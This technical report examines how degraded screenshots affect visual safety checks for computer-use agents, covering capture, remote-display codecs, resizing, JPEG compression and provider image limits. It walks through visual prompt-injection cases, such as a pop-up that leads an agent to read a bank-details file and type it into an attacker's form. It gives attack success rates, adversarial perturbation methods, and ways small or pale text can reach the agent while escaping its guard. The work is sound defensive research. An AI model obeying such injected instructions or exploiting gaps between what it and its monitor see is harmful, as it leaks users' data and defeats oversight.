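# Robustness of visual safety checks for computer-use agents under degraded screen images

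## Computer-use agents and the visual checks around them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so it can use programs that other software can't control in any other way. It also has access to its user's files and logins, while much of what appears on its screen comes from strangers. Developers therefore add safety checks, many of which inspect the same screenshots the agent uses. A visual safety check here means any component that inspects all or part of a screenshot to decide whether the agent may continue.

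### The agent loop

Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool* describes how the company's Claude models operate a computer. A user types a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model responds with a tool call, such as a left click at coordinates [512, 742]. A program on the developer's side performs the click on a real or virtual desktop, captures the screen and returns the image to the model. The model then makes its next tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls or the program reaches a step limit.

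Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one turn of an agent's loop as a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t). Here p is the prompt (system instructions plus the user's request), h_t is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, x_t is the current screenshot, and π is the model that turns these into the action a_t. An agent that works from pixels alone gets all its information about the machine's current state from x_t.

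Claude can return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and then a request for a new screenshot. Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep operation within a single turn. The same reasoning applies to automated checks, since one that runs only when a new screenshot arrives cannot block actions in the middle of a batch.

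### Pixels and page structure

Some agents receive a text description of a web page as well as, or instead of, a screenshot. The browser derives this description, called an accessibility tree, from the page's markup (HTML). It outlines the page's links, buttons and fields, and screen readers use it too. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude this tree with a reference on every element, so Claude can click "ref_2" without first finding the link in a screenshot. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, has a version for language models that uses the tree instead of pixels. Blur and compression in screen images don't affect agents that work only from the tree.

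The protection is incomplete because canvas-drawn interfaces, embedded video, remote-desktop windows and frames from other sites often have no useful entry in the tree. In those cases, Anthropic has the model fall back on screenshots and coordinates. An agent with access to page structure can therefore end up relying on pixels alone partway through a task.

Page structure also contains information that screenshots do not show. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups worded like ordinary sign-in, verification and permission notices. The button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file, and the address appeared only in the HTML. A check that receives only the screenshot cannot read that address, however sharp the image is.

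### Visual prompt injection

Visual prompt injection is text or imagery that an attacker places on a screen to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks for help buying glasses at the cheapest price. The agent opens a replica of Amazon, where a pop-up advertisement contains a form and an instruction to find a document on the computer that contains bank account information, read it, and use it to fill in the form. An agent that complies opens a mock file planted by the researchers and types the account details into the attacker's form. The attacker only needs to control some ordinary content, such as a shop page, an email or a chat message, and does not have to break into Amazon or know anything about the agent or the user's request.

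The benchmark first appeared in June 2025 and has 306 such cases on five platforms. Pop-ups carry the attack on the Amazon, Booking and BBC replicas, and messages carry it in the Messenger and email replicas. Cao and colleagues ran two Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use framework, with control of a whole machine, and six models in an open-source browser-use framework, confined to the web. A panel of three language models judged every log by majority vote, and on 100 hand-labelled logs it matched the human verdict on whether the attack had succeeded 95 times. Attack success rates, averaged over three runs, came out as follows:

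| Framework and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser-use, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
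| Browser-use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser-use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser-use, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The headline figures, up to 51% for computer-use agents and up to 100% for browser-use agents, are the worst results in each group. The 51% comes from only 13 Messenger cases, each run three times. Anthropic's framework had its own defence layer, the browser-use framework had none, and the two groups faced different malicious tasks, so the gap between them does not show that page structure makes agents easier to deceive. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the order of the two groups reverses on Messenger. The injected text was also in the HTML, where a browser-use agent could read it without using the image, so the browser-use results are weak evidence of how agents handle images.

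An agent can have a low success rate on malicious tasks because it lacks the ability to complete them. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a smaller model trained specifically for graphical interfaces. It began the malicious task in 79% of Amazon cases but completed none, because it could not carry out the steps. An agent that cannot read a blurred screen might similarly look safe because it is unable to finish the task.

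The 2025 numbers are out of date, as newer models have since been tested. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran part of VPI-Bench on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each model took a step towards the attacker's goal in 3 of 25 runs. Across both models, this happened in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with email or chat messages. These counts include attempts that a login page then stopped, so they overstate the attacks' success. The sample is also very small, so the estimates are imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 in 20 is about 9% to 49%.

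A separate test also found low attack success rates for the strongest models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report of a large public red-teaming competition, gives a rate of 3.13% for computer-use scenarios overall, with 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages can't be compared directly with those in the table above because the denominator includes every chat an attacker opened, even those that never led to a submitted attack.

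Not all deployable models have this resistance. Zhang and colleagues showed their innocuous-looking pop-ups to an undefended agent running Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and the attacker achieved its goal in 92.0% of the screenshot-only runs. The case for separate checks is strongest for models like this one, and in the inboxes and chats where even the newer models sometimes failed.

### Detectors, action guards and warnings

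A detector classifies the screen as malicious or harmless. It needs at least a screenshot, which is all that SnapGuard uses, combining image statistics with text recognition. The guard model in *WARD* (2026) can also use the page's HTML and the user's task. Developers handle flagged screens differently. Du and colleagues block a flagged page before the agent receives it. Anthropic runs classifiers over screenshots by default, and a flag steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. A false alarm is much more disruptive under blocking than under steering, so an error rate that is tolerable in a system that steers can be unacceptable in one that blocks.

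An action guard checks what the agent is about to do. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a guard that receives the user's task, a short written summary of the steps so far, the current screenshot and the proposed action. A quick first pass lets through actions that plainly serve the task. Any other action gets a longer analysis, which looks for injected instructions on the screen, interprets the action and predicts its consequences. The guard then returns "aligned" or "misaligned". If the action is misaligned, the guard also returns an explanation that the agent can use to propose a better one.

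In the glasses example, an action guard could stop the agent from opening a bank file without recognising the pop-up as an attack, since opening that file does not help with buying glasses. But the guard still depends on the screen image, because it cannot judge a click at [512, 742] without knowing what is at that position.

A warning is text that the developer adds to the agent's prompt. The agent still has to inspect the screen itself, using whatever image it has, because a warning doesn't add a separate check. Cao and colleagues warned agents to disregard on-screen instructions that did not fit the user's intent. Attack success fell for some combinations of model and platform and rose for others, with no significant effect overall. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same warning to their screenshot-only agent, the attack succeeded in 96.5% of runs, slightly more than without it. Putting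 four worked examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt cut the rate to 36.9%.

On newer models, the wording of the system prompt may do little to prevent or enable attacks. Saban tested hand-written attacks in web pages on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, varying the system prompt over 48 runs. No attack succeeded, even when the prompt told the agent to follow any notices on the page.

### How to score a check

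Suppose a test set has 100 malicious and 100 harmless screenshots, and a detector flags 80 of the malicious ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious inputs it flags, here 80%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, here 5%. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 80 of 85, or 94%. The F1 score combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.86.

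F1 depends heavily on the mix of the test set. If the same detector is tested on 10 malicious screens and 1,000 harmless ones, it flags 8 malicious screens and 50 harmless ones, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Detection rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, so they are better for comparing performance on clean and degraded images.

Attack success rate, the most quoted measure, is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. It depends on both the agent and the check. If the detector above misses 20 of 100 malicious pages and the agent falls for half of those, attack success is 10%. Suppose smaller screenshots then reduce the number of pages the detector catches from 80 to 40. If the agent also struggles to read the text and falls for only 10 of the 60 pages that get through, attack success is still 10%, so the rate doesn't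 show that the detector got worse.

With GPT-5.1 Thinking as its model, DeAction reached a precision of 89.9%, a detection rate of 76.8% and an F1 of 82.8% on a benchmark of 1,000 misaligned and 1,264 aligned actions. These figures imply about 86 false alarms, or 6.8% of the aligned actions. Because the guard runs at every step, a harmless task of 20 steps would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Errors on the same task probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but the per-step rate always understates how often a user's task is interrupted.

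Results also depend on the pages used for testing. *WARD* reports nearly perfect recall on benchmarks outside its training data, but on the pop-ups of Zhang and colleagues, its larger version lowered attack success against the screenshot-only agent only from 92.0% to 91.5%. The same authors ran 60 harmless tasks for each type of agent, and none of the detectors raised a false alarm. However, DeAction, run with the small Qwen model instead of its original one, raised alarms in 5 of the 60 screenshot-only runs and 43 of the 60 runs with page structure.

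### Degradation and attack

Degradation is a change to the screen image that nobody intended as an attack. For example, a developer may shrink the screenshot to fit a size limit, a remote-desktop link may compress it, or a stale frame may arrive after the screen has changed. Attacks are deliberate and include visible injections and adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to make a model err. Attacks are hardest to stop when the attacker knows the defence and adapts the attack to it.

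An injected instruction is shrunk and compressed along with the rest of the screen, so a check can face an attack in a degraded image. Testing the check therefore requires both malicious and harmless screens, each in clean and degraded form. Comparing the two forms shows whether degradation lowers the detection rate on malicious screens and whether it causes false alarms on harmless ones.

The attack studies above concentrate on variables other than image degradation. Cao and colleagues varied the timing of the injection, the defences and the relation between the user's task and the attacker's, while Saban kept the browser window at 1280 × 800 pixels throughout the main benchmark. Their results do not show whether a check that works on clean screenshots also works on the images a deployed system produces, which anyone deploying a visual check needs to know.

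## What happens to a screen image before a model sees it

A screenshot can go through five steps between the display and the model: capture, transmission from a remote machine, resizing by the agent software, file compression, and a second resizing by the model provider. Few deployments use all five. An agent in a virtual browser may need only capture and file compression, while an agent that works in a company application through a remote-desktop window can go through every step. Small text loses the most legibility, and visual prompt injections mostly consist of text, so the examples below follow a letter that is 12 pixels tall on the original screen.

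### Capture

A program can capture a screen image by copying the frame buffer, the memory that holds the colour of every pixel on a display. A browser can also draw its page straight into an image. PNG is lossless, so a capture saved directly as PNG keeps every pixel value.

The height of a letter in a screenshot depends on the device pixel ratio, the number of captured pixels per unit of the screen coordinates that programs use. Anthropic notes that this ratio is 2 on macOS Retina displays, so a window 1,440 units wide produces an image 2,880 pixels wide, and a letter 12 units tall is 24 pixels tall. If the developer halves the image's width and height, the letter is still 12 pixels tall. A 4K monitor without interface scaling is a harder case because the letter is only 12 pixels tall before any shrinking.

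A screenshot can also miss things that the user sees. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a dropdown menu that the operating system draws outside the browser's viewport. The menu appears on the user's monitor but not in the screenshot, so neither the agent nor a safety check on the same screenshot receives it.

A screenshot records one instant, so timing matters too. Google's sample code waits for the page to load after each action, then waits another second before taking the next screenshot. Anthropic's sample pauses for half a second by default. A pop-up that opens later is missing from the image, though it may be on the screen by the time the agent clicks. Anthropic recommends sending a timestamp with each screenshot. The timestamp has to go in the text of the request because, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude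 receives no image metadata.

### Remote display

Remote-display software encodes the frames of a distant desktop, sends them over a network and decodes them on the viewer's machine. The decoded image can permanently lose fine colour detail and briefly lose fine detail of any kind, and some frames may never appear.

Where the screen is captured determines whether any of this affects an agent. The sample desktop in OpenAI's *Computer use* guide runs a virtual display in a container, along with x11vnc, a program that streams the display to a remote viewer. Software that captures the display inside the container gets the original pixels, while a person watching the stream gets the encoded ones. But an agent that runs on a laptop and operates a remote application through a window often has only the encoded pixels.

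Windows machines use the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), whose RemoteFX codec Microsoft describes as a lossy codec for screen images. Its lossless mode is off unless an administrator enables it, according to *Configure RemoteFX Lossless Graphics*, a guide from the remote-access software vendor Parallels. Azure Virtual Desktop, a service that hosts Windows desktops in the cloud, can also encode the screen as H.264 or H.265 video. Video encoders predict each frame from earlier ones and send corrections, which they round to save space. Microsoft says the service's adaptive graphics feature changes encoding quality with the available bandwidth and the content of the screen. An agent can therefore receive different images of the same page at different times, so a test at one fixed quality covers only some of the images it will receive.

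#### Colour subsampling

Image and video encoders store one brightness value per pixel plus two colour channels. They often store the colour at lower resolution because human eyes are less sensitive to fine colour detail. In the 4:4:4 format every pixel has its own pair of colour values, while in 4:2:0 each block of 2×2 pixels shares one pair. This sharing halves the colour resolution in both directions and cuts the average from 3 values per pixel to 1.5.

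When adjacent columns of pixels share colour values, black text on white hardly changes, because it differs from its background in brightness. Red text on a green background of equal brightness differs only in colour, so a vertical stroke one pixel wide comes out about two pixels wide, with roughly half the colour contrast. At small sizes, the gaps inside letters fill in.

RDP has had a full-colour video mode for text, AVC444, for a decade. Microsoft (2016) enabled it by default only for desktops with a particular kind of virtual graphics card, and only the built-in Windows client supported it at the time. Azure Virtual Desktop still defaults to 4:2:0, but administrators can raise it to 4:4:4 without a graphics card (Microsoft, *Increase the chroma value to 4:4:4 for Azure Virtual Desktop*). Another RDP format, NSCodec, stores a colour-loss level from 1 to 7 and a subsampling flag in each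 compressed image (Microsoft, *2.2.2 NSCodec Compressed Bitmap Stream (NSCODEC_BITMAP_STREAM)*). A developer who controls the connection can inspect or change such settings, but an agent's screenshots don't reveal them.

#### Progressive refinement and late frames

RemoteFX also has a progressive version, which uses a wavelet transform to split an image into a coarse picture and layers of finer detail. Microsoft's *3.1.8.1 RemoteFX Progressive Codec Compression* describes how the encoder can use this transform to send a low-quality image first and refine it in later passes, and to send only the differences between the wavelet values of consecutive frames.

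A human viewer can easily tolerate a brief blur after a window opens in exchange for a quick response. The blur is more of a problem for an agent, because it takes screenshots right after its own actions, when the screen has just changed and is most likely to show the coarse version. The pauses in the sample code above were presumably meant for slow applications, but they also give the refinement time to arrive.

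Frames can arrive late or not at all, and the viewer's machine keeps displaying the last picture it decoded until the next update. Azure Virtual Desktop detects which areas have changed and sends less data for the rest, so a delayed update can leave old content on the screen. In VNC, the protocol that x11vnc uses, the viewer requests each update. A slow viewer makes fewer requests and may never receive a dialog that opened and closed between them. A stale frame can be sharp, so measures of image quality won't detect it, and a click based on it can hit whatever has since replaced the target.

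### Resizing by the agent software

The agent software next shrinks the captured image to meet a provider's size limit or to save money. Detail finer than the new pixel grid disappears.

Resampling computes each output pixel as a weighted average of input pixels near the matching position. Along one axis, with a scale factor s below 1, output pixel i has its centre at input position x_i = (i + ½)/s − ½. Its value is

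O_i = Σ_j k(s(j − x_i)) · I_j / Σ_j k(s(j − x_i)),

where I_j is input pixel j and k is the kernel, the function that sets the weights. Four choices are common:

- Nearest-neighbour copies the single closest input pixel and ignores the others. At a scale of 0.67 per side, about 55% of the input pixels have no effect on the result.
- Area averaging weights each input pixel by how much of it lies under the output pixel. The result is smooth and a little soft.
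- Bicubic uses a piecewise cubic curve that extends two output pixels to either side. Its outer weights are slightly negative, which sharpens edges and leaves faint halos around them.
- Lanczos uses k(x) = sinc(x) · sinc(x/3) for |x| < 3, where sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). It extends three output pixels to either side, preserves more fine detail than area averaging, and produces stronger halos.

Two components can use a kernel with the same name, such as "bicubic", and produce different images from the same screenshot. The Python library Pillow widens the kernel as the image shrinks, as in the formula above. OpenCV's bicubic mode keeps a fixed width of four input pixels, so under heavy shrinking it skips pixels much as nearest-neighbour does.

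#### The two-pixel limit

The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates light and dark pixels, so it repeats every two pixels. When an image is resized by a factor of s, a pattern that repeated every p pixels now repeats every s·p pixels. If s·p is less than 2, the new grid cannot represent the pattern.

A pattern of alternating black and white columns repeats every two pixels (p = 2). Shrunk by s = 0.67, it would repeat every 1.34 pixels, which is too fine for the smaller image to show. A good averaging filter turns most of it into flat grey. Nearest-neighbour instead picks input columns 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and so on, which are black, black, white, white, in a repeating sequence. The output therefore has clean stripes that repeat every four pixels, which were not on the original screen. Engineers call this kind of false pattern aliasing. Attackers can exploit it to make instructions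 appear only in the smaller image.

Shrinking a screenshot reduces the contrast of its letters before it destroys their shape. When area averaging scales the image to 0.67 of its original width and height, a black stroke one pixel wide covers at most 67% of an output pixel, so it turns dark grey at best. At a scale of 0.38, the stroke covers at most 38% and turns light grey, while the gaps between strokes darken towards the same shade.

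Anthropic reports in its May 2026 guide that Pillow's Lanczos filter, the macOS tool sips and other common resizing methods produced identical results in internal tests of clicking. A detector that measures edges or texture could still respond to halos from resizing that don't affect clicking.

#### Fitting a 4K screen into 3.75 megapixels

A 4K screen has 3840 × 2160 pixels, or 8.29 megapixels. Since the pixel count grows with the square of the side length, fitting it into 3.75 megapixels requires

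s = √(3.75 / 8.29) ≈ 0.67.

The 12-pixel letter becomes 8 pixels tall. With a budget of 1.15 megapixels, the scale is 0.37 and the letter is about 4.5 pixels tall, barely enough for the three horizontal bars of a capital E with a gap between each. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is reduced to 1280×720.

Shrinking a screenshot leaves fewer pixels in each letter, while running the desktop at a lower resolution does not. On a desktop that runs at 1280×720, the browser arranges the page for the smaller window and still draws letters 12 pixels tall. If a program shrinks a 4K capture to 1280×720, those letters end up 4 pixels tall. Although the two images have the same dimensions, a benchmark that runs its browser in a small window, as Saban's did at 1280×800, does not test the effect of shrinking.

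Agent software can recover detail by capturing a region again. Claude's zoom action returns part of the screen at full resolution, scaled to fit the usual screenshot dimensions. Zooming helps only when the model requests it, and a model has little reason to zoom in on a notice it hasn't detected.

### File compression

The software then writes the image to a file. PNG loses nothing, but its files can be large, and Anthropic suggests compressing large screenshots to improve performance. JPEG makes them smaller by discarding detail in the following steps:

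1. The encoder converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually reduces the colour to 4:2:0.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from each value.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values f(x, y) in a block as the amplitudes F(u, v) of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine.
4. It divides each amplitude by a number Q from a table and rounds the result: F_q = round(F/Q).
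5. It packs the rounded numbers without further loss.

The transform in the third step is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ_x Σ_y f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16],

where x and y run from 0 to 7, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The transform is reversible, so apart from the reduced colour, nearly all the loss comes from the rounding. A decoder multiplies F_q by Q to recover an approximate amplitude, which can be wrong by up to Q/2. Any amplitude smaller than Q/2 becomes zero. The tables generally have larger numbers for finer waves, and a lower quality setting raises all of them.

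This rounding affects faint text far more than bold text. Suppose a vertical line one pixel wide runs down the fourth column of a block and differs from its background by d brightness levels out of 255. Besides the average brightness, the block contains seven waves, with amplitudes √2 · d · |cos(7uπ/16)| for u = 1 to 7. At quality 25 in the common libjpeg encoder, the matching values of Q are 22, 20, 32, 48, 80, 102 and 122. A black line on white has d = 255, and all seven waves survive rounding. For pale grey on white with d = 20, only one survives, and the line becomes a smear four pixels wide and less than 7 levels deep. At quality 75, six of the seven survive for the pale line.

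An instruction in pale grey can be readable in the PNG and gone from the JPEG, while black text beside it remains clear. If the safety check receives one file and the agent the other, their inputs contain different text.

Bold text shows ringing instead. A sharp edge is the sum of many waves that cancel each other away from the edge. When the encoder rounds some of these waves, they no longer cancel completely, leaving ripples around the letter that can reach the border of the 8×8 block. The ripples can fill the gap that distinguishes a "c" from an "o".

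Repeated compression makes this worse, as Anthropic warns in its vision guide. If the software resizes the image between two JPEG passes, the letters shift relative to the blocks and the second encoder rounds a different set of amplitudes. The final file type doesn't show how many times the image has been through JPEG compression. In sample code from Orgo, a vendor of virtual desktops for agents, a function that returns PNG data for Google's Gemini model starts by decoding a JPEG screenshot, so the PNG preserves the JPEG's compression errors.

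### Resizing by the model provider

Providers may resize the developer's uploaded image again to fit the limits of the chosen model. These limits have changed quickly, and advice about them goes out of date within months.

In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic warned that images above a limit were "silently downscaled". The limit was 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total for the Claude 4.6 family, and 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels for Opus 4.7. The current computer-use toolset instead rejects an oversized screenshot with an error, so the developer has to shrink it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that oversized images sent in an ordinary message are still silently resized by default, but the developer can set an option in the request to get an error instead.

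The current rule limits both the long edge of an image and its number of patches, the 28×28-pixel squares that the model handles as units. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 patches, while other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. Anthropic scales an oversized image to the largest size that meets both limits and keeps its proportions. The patch limit is usually the stricter one, so on an older model a 1920×1080 screenshot becomes 1456×819, rather than the 1568×882 that the edge limit alone would allow. Anthropic then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels, which removes none of the image.

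OpenAI uses patches of 32×32 pixels and a setting called "detail". According to OpenAI, a request that omits the setting gets "auto", whose meaning varies by model. On GPT-6 Astra it leaves a 4K screenshot at full size. On GPT-5.4 it means "high", which shrinks the same screenshot to 2048×1152. The published rules give these results for a 3840×2160 screenshot:

| Model and setting | Main limits | Resulting image | The 12-pixel letter |
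|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px; 4,784 patches | 2576×1449 | 8.1 px |
| Other Claude models | 1,568 px; 1,568 patches | 1456×819 | 4.6 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, original or auto | 65,535 px; rejected above 30,000 patches | 3840×2160 | 12 px |
| GPT-5.6, high | 2,048 px; 2,500 patches | 2048×1152 | 6.4 px |
| GPT-5.4, high or auto | 2,048 px; 2,500 patches | 2048×1152 | 6.4 px |
| GPT-4o, high or auto | 2,048 px, then 768 px on the short side | 1365×768 | 4.3 px |
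| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 px | 512×288 | 1.6 px |

In the row for Claude 4.7 and later, the developer's software has to produce the smaller image if it uses the current toolset. The letter heights are calculated by simple proportion and don't account for any damage from earlier steps.

Google gives its limits in tokens, the units of model input, so they don't show the letter's final height. In the *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 and 4 models use 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the "ultra_high" level, which Google recommends for computer use. Developers who keep the default get half the recommended number of tokens, and the sample code for returning screenshots on Google's computer-use page doesn't set the level.

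#### Advice on screenshot size

Model developers recommend medium-sized screenshots because large images can exceed size limits and small ones lose detail. Anthropic's May guide recommends starting at 1280×720 for the 4.6 family and 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7, and advises against anything below 960×540 because small interface elements become too hard to identify. The newer tool page suggests 1024×768 or 1280×720 for desktop tasks and 1280×800 or 1366×768 for web applications, and advises against exceeding 1920×1080, although current models accept larger images. OpenAI prefers "original" detail for computer use, but reports strong performance at 1440×900 and 1600×900 for developers who need to shrink the image. None of this advice covers detecting injected text, and an image large enough for the agent to click accurately may still be too small for a safety check to read fine print.

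In long tasks, old screenshots can push a request to Claude past 20 images, and a stricter size limit then applies to every image in it. On its tool page, Anthropic tells developers to keep each side to 2,000 pixels, but its vision guide gives 3,000. An agent that sends 2576-pixel screenshots may have to drop old ones or switch to smaller images partway through a task. If it switches to 2000×1125, the letter shrinks from 8 pixels to about 6. A short test would miss this change because it would never exceed 20 images.

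### Different versions of one screen

Suppose an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 works on a user's 4K monitor, and a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the same screenshots in ordinary messages. The agent's software shrinks each screenshot to 2576×1449, so a 12-pixel letter on the monitor is 8 pixels in the agent's copy. Haiku 4.5 has the older image-size limits, so Anthropic shrinks the guard's copy to 1456×819, which leaves the letter fewer than 5 pixels, and no error appears. Developers have a financial reason to build it this way, since a thousand 4K images cost about $19 on Opus 5.5 and $1.56 on Haiku 4.5 at the prices in Anthropic's vision guide.

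In this arrangement, a small-print instruction could be legible to the agent but not to the guard. The reverse can happen if a detector runs on the full-size capture before any shrinking. The detector may then flag text that the agent could never have read, and it will miss any pattern that the shrinking creates. Anthropic's built-in classifiers scan what the tools return, so they work on images that the developer has already resized.

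Coordinates can point to the wrong place even when every copy of the image is sharp. If the agent proposes a click at [512, 742] in its 2576-pixel image, the same spot in the guard's 1456-pixel image is [289, 419]. A guard that receives the unconverted coordinates may approve or reject the wrong button. Google's models avoid this by returning positions on a 1000×1000 grid whatever the image size, though on a 4K screen each horizontal step covers almost four pixels.

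A user who approves an action may see yet another version of the image, such as a remote stream that lags behind the agent's capture or shows colours at half resolution. A developer has to save the image at every handover to find out which version each party received. Anthropic recommends inspecting the files that the software sends and publishes the function that computes their final size, so a developer can also calculate the dimensions of the guard's copy.

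## How agents perform on degraded screens

Published tests of agents on degraded screens measure grounding, which means finding the screen position of the element an instruction refers to, and the ability to finish whole tasks, which takes many correct clicks in a row. Shrinking the screenshot hurt both, and it did far more harm than blur, noise or colour changes in the one study that compared them. Most of the evidence on shrinking comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The main test of newer models altered web pages and apps rather than the image files.

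### Grounding in small images

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, compared how several kinds of image degradation affect three grounding models of about 7 billion parameters each: SeeClick, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B. They used ScreenSpot-v2, which pairs screenshots from phones, desktops and websites with descriptions of text or icons to locate. A model's answer is correct if the point it returns, or the centre of the box it returns, lies inside the target.

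They applied Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel), colour jitter and contrast changes. They left out lighting, perspective and rotation, because a screenshot involves no camera. In a separate test they capped the image at 256×784 pixels. The cap is probably a budget rather than a shape, since it equals 256 patches of 28×28 pixels, or 200,704 pixels in all. To fit it, a 1920×1080 screenshot has to shrink to about 597×336, which leaves a 12-pixel letter less than 4 pixels tall. Accuracy changed as follows:

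| Target | OS-Atlas, high resolution | OS-Atlas, capped | UGround, high resolution | UGround, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.14% | 72.41% | 96.21% | 94.48% |
| Phone, icon | 72.99% | 41.23% | 83.89% | 70.14% |
| Desktop, text | 92.78% | 48.45% | 94.85% | 85.05% |
| Desktop, icon | 66.43% | 26.43% | 75.71% | 55.00% |
| Web, text | 89.32% | 43.16% | 91.88% | 65.81% |
| Web, icon | 78.32% | 37.44% | 78.33% | 50.74% |
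| Average | 82.33% | 44.85% | 86.81% | 70.20% |

Under the cap, OS-Atlas lost 37 points on average and UGround lost 17. The largest drop among the other four kinds of noise was 5.27 points, for OS-Atlas under blur. That comparison depends on how strong each kind of noise was, which the paper doesn't report. Heavy blur removes the same fine detail as shrinking, so stronger blur might have lowered scores as much as the cap did.

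The loss also varied with the type of screen. UGround lost less than 2 points on phone text and 26 on web text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phone interfaces are easier because they are simpler. Phone apps also tend to show text and buttons larger relative to the screen, so the cap removes less of each target. A test on phone text alone would have missed UGround's much larger loss on web text.

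The cap is low by current standards. Anthropic's limit for its older models allows nearly six times as many pixels, and of the provider settings described earlier, only the "low" detail level on GPT-6 Astra produces a smaller image. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports that a milder change, zooming the browser out to 70%, also lowered the accuracy of grounding models that score over 85% on standard benchmarks. Zooming out keeps the smaller letters sharp and fits more of the page on the screen, so some of the errors may come from the new layout rather than from lost detail.

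#### Attacks at two resolutions

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial perturbations, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. In the untargeted version, the attacker had access only to the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into numerical features. The attack searched for the pixel changes that moved those features furthest from their original values:

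maximise ‖f(s + δ) − f(s)‖² with every pixel change in δ at most 16,

where s is the screenshot and f is the encoder. The paper reports the share of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removed. For UGround this was 41.32% at high resolution and 70.90% under the cap. In absolute terms, UGround still found about 52% of the targets in attacked high-resolution images, but only about 21% in attacked small ones.

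In the targeted version, the attacker had full access to the model and tried to make it click in a region in the top-left corner covering 0.04% of the image, or about 38×22 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen. The attack succeeded in 9.85% of cases on UGround at high resolution and in 23.30% under the resolution cap. The rates for OS-Atlas were lower, at 0.43% and 3.66%, perhaps because it returns a box instead of a point, which is harder to steer. SeeClick, which the study tested only at low resolution, clicked in the corner in 76.33% of cases.

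Testing attacks at full resolution can therefore understate the risk to a system that shrinks its screenshots. But the experiment favours the attacker, because the paper's formulas add the perturbation to the image the model receives, with no resizing or compression afterwards.

### Whole tasks on half-size screenshots

An agent can sometimes recover from a missed click, so a grounding error doesn't always make a task fail. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests agents on whole tasks. Its benchmark applies nine corruptions to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a set of everyday and professional jobs on an Ubuntu virtual machine, for a total of 3,321 corrupted tasks.

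Five of the corruptions are visual: pop-ups, lower resolution, red stars scattered over the screen, a subtitle, and an extra application window. The other four are an accidental click, minimised applications, a lost network connection and a locked screen. Only the lower resolution is degradation of the whole image in the sense used here. The software captures the screen at 1920×1080 and shrinks the screenshot to 960×540, which turns a 12-pixel letter into a 6-pixel one. Success rates fell for all nine models:

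| Model | Clean | Half-size screenshot | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 11.69% | 52% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 14.32% | 36% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 10.03% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 6.38% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 6.98% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 4.82% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 3.68% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 2.54% | 40% |
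| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97% | 1.64% | 59% |

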